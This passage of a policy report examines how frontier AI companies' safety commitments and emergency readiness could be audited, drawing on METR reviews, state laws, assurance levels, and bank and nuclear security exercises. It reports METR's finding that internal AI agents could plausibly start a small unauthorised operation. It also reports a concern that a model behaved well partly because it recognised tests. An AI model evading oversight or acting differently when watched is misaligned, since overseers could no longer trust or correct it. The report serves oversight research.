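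Anthropic had made the commitment by May 2025, when Homewood and colleagues cited it. At roughly one review a year, the first should have taken place by about the middle of 2026. Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to the policy, last updated on 26 May, doesn't list a review, though one may still have taken place. AIWI, an organisation concerned with whistleblowing at AI companies, mentions in passing an "RSP review with METR" (RSP is the Responsible Scaling Policy) in which Anthropic informally shared information about its reporting system. This may have been the compliance review or something else. Anthropic promises only to commission a review, not to publish the result or say that it happened, so it could keep its promise while disclosing less than the minimalist version in the table.

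In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its own conduct and admitted to several lapses under the first version of its safety policy. It had finished one round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. It had also changed one set of tests without updating the policy, which was a breach on one reading of the text. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and a three-day delay does seem unlikely to be dangerous. It responded to the missed deadline by lengthening the interval from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. That may be true, but the argument would be more convincing from an outsider, because Anthropic has to meet the deadline itself.

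*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, confirms that Anthropic kept the yearly review when it rewrote its framework in February 2026. (Both write for GovAI, a research centre, and Williams also co-authored the Homewood paper.) But the rewrite changed what a reviewer can check. Anthropic removed language implying that it would pause development if it could not keep the risks acceptable, and turned some of its future security commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it describes as ambitious but not as hard commitments. Missing such a goal does not break a promise, so a compliance reviewer has little to report. But Risk Reports are due every three to six months, which gives the reviewer more dates and documents to check than before.

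Version 3 also introduced an outside review of the Risk Reports, which is closer to a review of adequacy. The reviewer sees a nearly unredacted report and publishes a judgement of its reasoning, its evidence and the level of risk. Anthropic must arrange this review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that outsiders cannot assess the conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has also been able to request a review.

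A review of procedure and a review of substance can reach opposite results on the same document. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines part of Anthropic's February report and concludes that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. A procedural reviewer could have passed that section if it had the right signatures and came out on time.

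### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In May 2025, when twelve companies had published frameworks, Homewood and colleagues named only two, Anthropic and G42 (a technology company in the United Arab Emirates), that had committed to outside compliance reviews. In its framework at that time, OpenAI promised outside audits of its security controls. These would cover the protection of model weights, for example, but not whether OpenAI had tested a model when it said it would or whether the right committee had approved a release.

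Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council reviews the company's response plans, but it is an internal body. Homewood and colleagues also use the company's framework as an example of wording that is hard to check. Google DeepMind wrote that it expected the measures for each level of security "to evolve substantially", a description that almost any later measure would fit. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company specify which sources would lead it to change its measures, how it would choose new ones, and who would be responsible for introducing them.

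Anthropic's documents have similar gaps. In 2025 its policy said that the company "may also" consult outside experts before certain decisions, so it could comply without asking anyone. OpenAI's framework is the most likely to have changed since then, because Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

### Audits required by law

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI companies. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315) became law in July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the audits apply to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. They start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

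Every year, such a company must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act requires companies to follow their own published frameworks, so the auditor must also check whether they do. A framework must cover internal governance, cybersecurity and risks from the internal use of models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. MS Law Group, describing the bill before the governor signed it, adds that auditors must look for material gaps and that a summary of each audit becomes public. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company, according to a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft.

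Some of this comes close to testing readiness. According to Carahsoft's summary, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it. To check this, an auditor would need to know when staff first learned of an incident and when the report went out, the same dates that mattered in the Medicare case. But the auditor would be checking only whether Illinois officials heard in time, and the victim might still hear nothing for a month.

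The fines are small by the industry's standards. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, while OpenAI was recently spending $1 million every two days to search its records for incidents. A bad public summary may worry a company more than the fine, especially if it is about to sell shares or sign a government contract.

An auditor may also find that a company's legal duties and its best-known promises are covered in different documents. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and says that its Responsible Scaling Policy is not designed to cover them all. If the Frontier Compliance Framework is the document the Act treats as the company's framework, an Illinois auditor could approve Anthropic's compliance without checking whether it had kept its promises about Risk Reports.

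New York's RAISE Act is similar to the Illinois law but doesn't require an annual independent audit. Illinois lawmakers closely followed the RAISE Act's amended text, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) describes the Illinois, New York and California laws as similar, with the audit as the prominent exception. Once the New York law takes effect, on 1 January 2027 according to Mondaq, large developers must publish a framework, comply with it, and send state officials their risk assessments and incident reports. Without a required audit, officials will depend largely on what the companies tell them.

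In the European Union, the safety chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fills in the details of duties under the EU's AI Act. Homewood and colleagues cite the Code's third draft, from 2025, as recommending that companies assess whether they will adhere to their frameworks. Under that draft, the company assesses its own future conduct, whereas an Illinois auditor will examine what the company has already done. Past conduct is easier to prove and leaves less room for optimism.

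### Passing by promising less

A company can pass a compliance review by promising very little, or by weakening a promise before the review. In May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote to narrow the range of attackers its main security standard covered. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone whom a state had compromised. A reviewer in June would have found it easier to pass Anthropic, even if its defences had not changed.

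The Illinois law only partly addresses this. According to Skadden, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A company can still weaken a promise, but the rule makes it hard to do so without the public finding out.

Williams and Freund give the best defence of allowing such changes. Under its old policy, they argue, Anthropic had a strong incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, because the declaration would have triggered very costly precautions or a pause. An escape clause also let it lower its precautions if competitors did not match them. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they would rather it admitted as much than retain a promise it was unlikely to honour. Their first reaction to the new version was negative, and they still worry that other companies will use it as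 an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without offering anything in return. But they point out that frameworks have to change as models do, and a company that could never relax a rule would have a reason to write only easy ones.

Williams and Freund are right that changes can be legitimate, but a reviewer can still make them visible. The reviewer should judge each action by the version in force that day, then list every change since the last review that would have turned a failure into a pass. Reviewing Anthropic this way would take a fair amount of work, because it has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A review of the year to July 2026 would have to cover six. Anthropic does publish its old versions and a log of changes, so the reviewer wouldn't have to reconstruct them.

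Homewood and colleagues partly address the problem of commitments that were weak from the start by suggesting that companies require reviewers to point out every commitment too vague to assess. A report that lists fifteen of these is embarrassing even if the company passes on everything else. Judging whether the clear commitments are strong enough requires an adequacy review, which Homewood and colleagues leave to separate work.

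Neither suggestion addresses commitments that are missing from the company's framework. If the framework doesn't specify who can shut down a model at night, a compliance reviewer has no grounds to fail the company, even if nobody can.

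## Auditing the whole organisation

An organisation-level audit can fault a company for something it never promised to do. For example, an auditor would report that nobody can shut down a model at night, even if the company's safety framework does not mention it. Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for auditing the company as a whole. They argue that risk arises from digital systems, computing hardware and governance together, and they see whole-company audits as the best protection against abstraction errors.

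The digital systems include every model, released or not, along with its filters and the software that keeps intruders out. For hardware, auditors need to know how much computing power the company has, who can use it, and what it is used for. Governance covers who decides on training and release, how the company responds to incidents, whether staff cut corners, and how well everyone understands who is responsible for what.

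Auditors can check one kind of evidence against another. If executives say they have paused training but computing records show every chip running at full load, auditors can ask what the chips are running. The explanation may be innocent, such as heavy use by customers, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a company that can't account for its computing power may not fully understand its own activities, or may be trying to mislead its auditors. Knowing how the company works also helps auditors decide how far to trust its documents. For example, a risk assessment deserves more suspicion if its author's manager was eager to release the model that week.

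### Four categories of risk

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories of risk. "Intentional misuse" includes hacking, fraud and help with weapons. "Unintended system behaviour" ranges from an agent permanently deleting important files to people losing control of an AI system. "Information security" covers theft of model weights, research secrets and customers' data, and sabotage of the systems. "Emergent social phenomena" are harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence or self-harm. A readiness plan mostly concerns unintended system behaviour and information security.

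The researchers compared their list with the 300 most recent entries in the public AI Incident Database. The list covered every incident except those that did little harm or didn't involve a frontier system. This is a weak test for a readiness review, which is largely about things that have not happened yet. The researchers left slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise, off the list because they wanted harms that auditors can link directly to something a company did or failed to do.

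In each category, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Existing regulations mostly require a company to have a safety policy but specify little about its contents. Information security is the only category that company policies, the California and New York laws and the EU's Code of Practice all cover in full.

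### The AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how good the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that the safeguards are terrible. The differences between levels are easiest to see in the earlier promise that an engineer on duty can cut off a misbehaving system within an hour.

At AAL-1 ("limited assurance"), auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one AI system. They can query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch off its filters. They get little information about the organisation beyond a chart, a list of key staff, some written statements and a few interviews about who reports to whom. They take most of this on trust. They could confirm that the company has a written cut-off procedure and a named person to carry it out, but could easily miss that nobody follows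 it. They would also miss undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a similar reliance on a company's word. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist", and its answers increased METR's confidence that the test results weren't misleading.

An AAL-2 ("moderate assurance") audit takes months at least. Auditors see records of the company's decisions and use of computing power, samples of its training logs, and information on past incidents. They interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. They also rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. Their conclusions rest mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, though they still assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. They could ask the night staff about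 the cut-off, read the logs from the last incident, and discover that the cut-off took three hours. They could also catch a company that showed them only its favourable results.

At AAL-3, "high assurance", the lead auditor stays for years and may examine any system, process or decision. The auditors watch major training runs, releases and safety exceptions as they happen, so they would see a slow cut-off when it occurred. They would detect most concealment, but they still have to assume that their monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Someone who believed the company would exploit every chance to cheat wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

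AAL-4, "very high assurance", is meant for a sceptic. It borrows from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think it might one day be necessary to check an AI agreement between the United States and China. Several independent teams would inspect buildings at short notice, use logs that show any tampering, and take apart samples of hardware to look for hidden changes. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for revealing unaccounted-for computing power. Even then, the auditors would have to assume that nobody had invented a new way to cheat or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

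In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardising their methods. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon, and they were very uncertain about both estimates. The main obstacle to the upper levels is that auditors must show that nothing is missing from what they have seen. This is hard because a tiny software change can switch off a safety feature, and someone can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

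AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies. A readiness review probably needs at least AAL-2, because at AAL-1 auditors learn only how the company's processes apply to a single system.

### What the assessment covers

Auditors could answer most of the questions in the table with the kinds of evidence that Brundage and colleagues want them to see. The failing answers on security and board oversight are invented. The other failing answers come from real companies, and four of them are criticisms from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026).

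| Part of the plan | Question | Records, interviews and tests | Example of a failing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning signs** | Would staff notice that a model had become dangerous, and who decides that it has? | Test results for unreleased models, raw answers from staff surveys, interviews with researchers | Anthropic treated a missing survey answer as a "no", as METR found |
| **Authority to stop** | Who can halt a training run or a release tonight, and who can overrule them? | Written powers, records of past delays, separate interviews with executives and the staff on duty | The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt deployment without the executives |
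| **Security** | Could a thief copy the model weights, and how quickly can the company tighten its defences? | Access logs, building plans, supplier contracts, attempted break-ins by hired testers | The plan allows three months for new defences, but nobody has asked the suppliers how long they need |
| **Internal deployment** | Which unreleased models do staff use, with what permissions, and who assessed the risk first? | A list of models taken from system logs, computing records, risk assessments with dates | The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to assess risks before broad internal use "rather than after" |
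| **Emergency response** | How long does it take to notice an incident, contain it and tell those affected? | Alerts, message threads, incident tickets, contact lists, rehearsals | OpenAI documented the Medicare breach by 12 August and told Australia on 10 September |
| **Staffing of safety work** | Do the safety teams have the people, time and computing power that the plan assumes? | Staff lists, vacancies, computing budgets, interviews about workload | The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI |
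| **Board oversight** | Do directors hear about risks from anybody besides the managers, and what have they done about them? | Board papers and minutes, interviews with directors | Directors learned of a serious incident from the newspapers |
| **Channels for staff concerns** | Can employees report a danger without going through their manager or risking their job? | Policies, exit agreements, case files, private interviews, anonymous surveys | Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which the Future of Life Institute says undermines its whistleblowing policy |

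Some of these answers might look better from inside the company. Google DeepMind, for example, may well have a body that can halt deployment but not have said so publicly. The institute also wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body. That worry is reasonable, although someone has to make the final decision. An auditor could ask how often the leaders have overruled the group, whether they had to give written reasons, and whether the board found out.

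Asking several people the same question takes little effort and can be revealing. If the chief executive, the head of safety and the engineer on the night shift each name a different person who can stop a training run, the company has a problem even if its documents are good.

An auditor should be cautious about treating an unused power as a failure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not use its power to request an outside review of the August 2026 report, and says he would at least request one next time. The trustees may have had a good reason, since outsiders were already due to review parts of the report. The trust's minutes would show whether the trustees had discussed requesting a review.

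### METR's work inside the companies

METR has done more of this kind of work than any other outside body. It has reviewed companies' own risk assessments and written others itself. METR says it accepts no payment for either, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

METR first reviewed an Anthropic risk report in an October 2025 pilot. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotaging its work in ways that could lead to catastrophe. METR read the full draft, obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation, and agreed that the risk was low (METR, 2025). It disputed part of the reasoning and judged the redactions to the public version justified on balance. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

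The reviewers became more critical in 2026. In March, METR (2026) accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 acting against its developers' intentions was very low but not negligible, but called several of the supporting claims weak. One concern was that the model might have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. The May review of the February Risk Report found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. In addition to the miscounted response, the survey behind it had a small sample and coarse answer options. METR (2026) still agreed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the model automating research. Its own tests and other evidence since the model's release suggested that the model couldn't do such research in the key fields.

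Both reviews relied partly on what happened after the model's public release. METR wrote in March that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. There is no such evidence for models that only employees use, which a readiness plan has to cover.

METR also keeps its criticism visible after a company responds to it. It published two versions of both its March and May reviews, one covering Anthropic's original report and one covering the revised text, and it tells readers to prefer the first. Readers can therefore see what the company had got wrong before an outsider pointed it out.

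In February and March 2026, METR assessed four developers as companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how staff used the models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. It looked at what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harm, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It used its own tests, incidents that the companies reported privately, and information about how they monitored their agents. One researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic to test its monitoring software.

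METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected the danger to grow in the following months. METR says its broad access let it state these limits without the caveats its earlier work had needed. It also says assessors could repeat such an exercise periodically instead of waiting for each new release.

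METR found that the agents would probably lose if the company investigated and made a determined effort to stop them. Readiness therefore depends heavily on whether the company would do so, and how soon, which in turn depends on its staff and chain of command. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach, so a prompt investigation is not a safe assumption.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took 11 weeks and drew on staff interviews, informal polls and data on unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the speed-up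 to AI.

That result is good evidence for looking beyond public products. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone counting only public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump, but the internal models ruled that out.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not describing her own investigation, went further and thought Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If well-informed people can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, staff may not know when to act on it. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months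 after the date it covered, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two more internal models.

The autumn assessment comes fairly close to AAL-2 in length and access, but it covered only one subject. METR did not set out in either of its exercises to establish who could stop a training run, what the board knew, or who would contact the government.

### Grading companies from outside

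The Future of Life Institute covers more companies but sees much less of each. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators at nine companies up to 3 June. Most of the evidence was public, plus a survey that five of the companies answered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai). Seven experts read the evidence and graded each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

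Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. In governance and accountability, which is closer to what a readiness review would examine, Anthropic got the highest grade, a B, and four companies got an F. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety.

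The institute doesn't need a company's permission to grade it, so the index can cover a company that would never give METR access, and no company can redact the result. The index keeps most of its indicators the same between editions, so readers can track a company over time. Its recommendations are specific enough for a readiness reviewer to use as a list of starting points.

But the panel can't check what the companies tell it. The survey has 34 questions, 16 about whistleblowing policies and only three about internal deployment. Ten of the 37 indicators measure how openly a company shares information, so a secretive company is at a disadvantage, which may be fair.

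The summer's incidents show how little a grade reveals about performance in an emergency. The institute ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, with a C+, largely for its broad testing and its work with outside testers. Fifteen days after the institute stopped collecting evidence, an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal. The grade could still be right, since OpenAI may well have had the broadest testing programme, but the panel had no way to find out how long the company would take to notice a breach.

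### Secrecy, cost and scarce auditors

Companies object most strongly on grounds of secrecy. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Assessors are also targets for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March, and that in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

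Other industries have ways to lower this risk. Before a merger, buyers often have a company's secrets examined in a "clean room" (a sealed-off space or computer system) by a team that takes no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, including company laptops for auditors and splitting the work so that no auditor sees everything. They say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

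In October, Anthropic adopted some of these measures. It gave six METR employees hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly dispute the redactions.

Such measures do less for outside readers, who still have to take much of the result on trust. In the autumn assessment, which was separate from this arrangement, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work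 harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature in this field. A financial auditor can keep the client's books private because accountants agree on how to check them. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. She thinks withholding evidence therefore matters a great deal, because nobody can develop proper standards while relying on judgements whose basis is secret.

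McCandlish and Cotra both make valid points about research on how to build better AI, but a readiness review would need far fewer secrets from that research. A rival gains little from learning that Anthropic has two people on call at night, or that OpenAI used to take weeks to notify a victim. Publishing security weaknesses before the company has fixed them, however, would help thieves. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, the executives and in some cases regulators, and giving the public a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

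Cost is a weaker objection. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. Illinois starts to require audits at $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. A company that pays while its rivals don't is still at a disadvantage, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want the whole industry to take part.

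The larger burden may be the time an audit takes from the company's own staff. The people who can explain how a model behaves or who approved its release are often the ones who have to deal with the next emergency. Auditors can reduce this burden by automating routine checks and, if they have access to internal systems, by looking up many documents themselves, but they still need to interview staff.

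The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve with money. An organisation-level audit needs people who understand AI testing, security and corporate governance, plus specialists in subjects such as biological weapons. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. He still preferred the arrangement to having none, and wanted more evaluators as the models became more capable. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialist firms for parts of the work, and that academics train as auditors. They warn that requiring more audits than qualified people can do would encourage corner-cutting.

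Qualified auditors may also turn down work on the riskiest systems, and sensibly so, because an audit firm is usually tiny compared with the company it examines and a lawsuit over a bad finding could ruin the firm. Brundage and colleagues propose that lawmakers protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, as long as this doesn't leave both auditor and developer free of liability when something goes wrong.

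## Testing the plan with live exercises

An auditor needs an exercise to find out what the engineer on night duty would do in an emergency, because in an interview the engineer can only describe what they expect to do. The exercise should preferably be live and involve whichever colleagues happen to be on duty, since staff in a "tabletop" exercise only talk through their response.

Mock attacks on American nuclear plants provide some of the best evidence that defences can fail in ways their owners don't expect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has staged these attacks since 1991. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that by 1998, 57 of the 68 operating plants had been tested. At 27 of them, the guards could not stop the attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security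 beforehand. Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, is a long-standing critic of the NRC, but he agrees that the plants have improved a great deal since then.

NRC staff wrote in 2026 that exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't readily see in a plant's security plans. After watching some exercises, for example, inspectors advised plants on how guards should move and identify targets so they would be less likely to shoot one another.

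Interviews can miss such problems too. OpenAI says its staff thought of the Medicare breach as a technical matter. People usually don't know they are making that kind of mistake, so they are unlikely to mention it to an auditor.

Reviewers should still read the plan before running an exercise. If the plan names nobody who can shut a system down, they can find that out without waking thirty people at night.

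### Secret attacks on European banks

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires the most important financial firms to let professional testers attack them. Article 26 of DORA, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires a test at least every three years, though the responsible authority can ask a firm to test more or less often. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the method, which follows TIBER-EU, a testing framework that the European Central Bank (ECB) first published in 2018.

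An ordinary penetration test looks for technical flaws, often in a single system. The Commission wants testers to carry out a complete attack on the firm, including its people and procedures. Testing an AI model differs from testing the company that runs it in much the same way.

The staff who defend the bank's systems, the "blue team", don't know about the test. A small "control team" inside the bank manages it, and test managers from the authority follow every phase and approve the main documents. DORA also has rules on who may act as a tester.

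Once the authority notifies a bank that a test is due, the bank has three months to submit a project plan and a code name, and six months to submit a list of the critical functions the test will cover. An outside threat intelligence provider then studies who might attack the bank and how, which typically takes about four weeks. The head of the control team selects at least three scenarios from the provider's proposals. At most one may be speculative rather than based on known threats.

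The testers then have at least 12 weeks to attack the bank's live systems and try to reach "flags", which are targets agreed in advance. They report to the control team and the test managers every week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. Without this help, one strong outer defence could end the test early and leave the inner defences untested.

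When the attack is over, the control team tells the defenders about it. The testers have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks, the defenders must write their own account and replay the attack with the testers, step by step. Once the authority confirms that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a remediation plan. For each weakness, the plan must give the root cause, the proposed fix, when it should be finished, who is responsible, and the risk of not fixing it.

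According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the test doesn't result in a "pass or fail". The authority attests that the bank met the testing requirements, which a bank can meet even if the testers reached every flag.

These tests reveal more about whether the defenders notice an attack than about what the directors would do about it, because the bank's management body knows about the test. If the defenders raise the alarm, the control team can stop it from spreading, which sensibly keeps the bank from reporting a fake attack to the finance ministry. But a readiness reviewer mostly wants to know how the directors would decide, so at least some of them could not be told about the test.

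### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

In a "force-on-force" exercise, mock attackers with laser equipment and blank ammunition try to fight their way to a nuclear plant's safety equipment. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, each plant had such an inspection about once every eight years before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and has had one every three years since. Congress made the three-year interval a legal requirement in 2005.

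The attackers act within the "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the attackers a plant must be able to defend against, including their weapons and tactics. Until the rules changed in 2026, an inspection took two weeks on site. In the first week, inspectors toured the plant, studied its defences and ran tabletop drills on a mock-up. They then designed attacks aimed at possible weaknesses, with advice from serving members of the US Special Operations Command. The attackers rehearsed for two weeks before carrying out the attacks.

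Unlike a bank's defenders, the guards can't be tested by surprise. The NRC gives the plant notice, partly for safety and partly because a second set of guards must protect the plant while the first takes part in the exercise.

Inspectors select a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel. An exercise is "ineffective" if the attackers simulate destroying or disabling the whole set, and "marginal" if they get only part of it. It is "indeterminate" if something artificial about the exercise spoiled the result. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 exercises in 2025, of which 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective.

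After a failure, the plant puts temporary protection in place where necessary while it works on a lasting fix, and inspectors later check its progress. But every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 resulted in a "green" finding, the lowest of the NRC's four grades, which means very low significance. Readers can't tell which findings matter if an exercise in which attackers could have wrecked a reactor gets the lowest grade.

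| | European banks under DORA | American nuclear plants until mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who plays the opponent** | Professional testers, using research into the bank's likely attackers | Mock attackers from teams that the industry manages, under NRC supervision |
| **How often** | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval | At least every three years |
| **What the defenders know** | Nothing, unless they detect the test | That an exercise is coming |
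| **What counts as failure** | No formal definition, but the reports list each weakness | The attackers simulate the loss of a complete target set |
| **What must follow** | A joint replay, a remediation plan and an attestation | Temporary protection where necessary, a lasting fix and later checks by inspectors |

Nuclear plants also hold emergency preparedness exercises under a separate programme. According to the NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the plants develop the scenarios themselves, and the programme emphasizes whether they can identify their own deficiencies. That emphasis would suit an AI company, because a company that rehearses a shutdown badly but accurately describes what went wrong is in a better position than one that does equally badly and thinks it went well.

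### The dispute over grades

The NRC has moved its mock attacks closer to this model. In April 2026 the commissioners approved a new procedure that took effect on 1 July. Inspectors no longer label an exercise effective or ineffective. They still choose the targets, but a plant can write the detailed scenario for their approval. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), plants will run the exercises themselves after the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, and the NRC will only observe.

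NRC staff argued that the labels had created a "win or lose" mindset and led to disputes over scenario planning. Artificial features such as time-outs could also distort the outcome. In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the plants' larger role. "They know their facilities better than we do," he said, and he expected their knowledge to make the attacks more realistic. The staff also estimated that inspectors would need 32 hours to approve a plant's scenarios, compared with 96 to develop their own.

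The staff also listed as disadvantages that plants' scenarios might vary in quality, and that people might think the NRC was less independent or that plants had less responsibility for correcting their failures. The staff had wanted two exercises at each inspection, because a single exercise can end quickly or test only one line of attack, but the commissioners kept the number at one.

Lyman objects most strongly to letting plants run their own tests, because he thinks they would have too many opportunities to make sure the guards win. The industry proposed something similar before the 2001 attacks. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the NRC's tests at the time, called it a "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping" of whatever the industry decided it could afford.

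Groom has a point about labels, since people who expect a verdict will argue about it, but removing the labels also removes information. The commissioners told staff to adjust their oversight promptly if performance declines significantly, but outsiders will have a harder time seeing a decline once the annual report to Congress no longer counts ineffective exercises. An AI company could avoid much of this problem by publishing measurements instead of a verdict. Its managers might dispute whether they "failed" an exercise, but they would find it harder to dispute that they took three hours to reach the person in charge.

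### What AI companies have promised

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, provided for safety drills. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025 and, after the attack on Hugging Face, planned to rewrite its safety rules again. A reviewer would have to check whether each revision kept the drills and whether OpenAI actually ran them.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's policy in May 2025 included "incident readiness exercises". The institute's summary doesn't include any results or describe what staff rehearsed. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

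A company can keep a promise to hold drills by having a half-hour conversation in a meeting room, so a reviewer should ask for the record of its latest exercise. The record should show the scenario, who took part, whether they knew in advance, and how long each step took. It should also list the problems found, since an exercise that found none was probably too easy, and what the company changed afterwards.

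METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring resembles the attack phase of a European bank test, but it mainly covers the first step of an emergency, noticing that something is wrong. The incidents of 2026 tested the later steps by accident, and they provide realistic times for judging a drill. For example, OpenAI says it alerted New South Wales within 48 hours.

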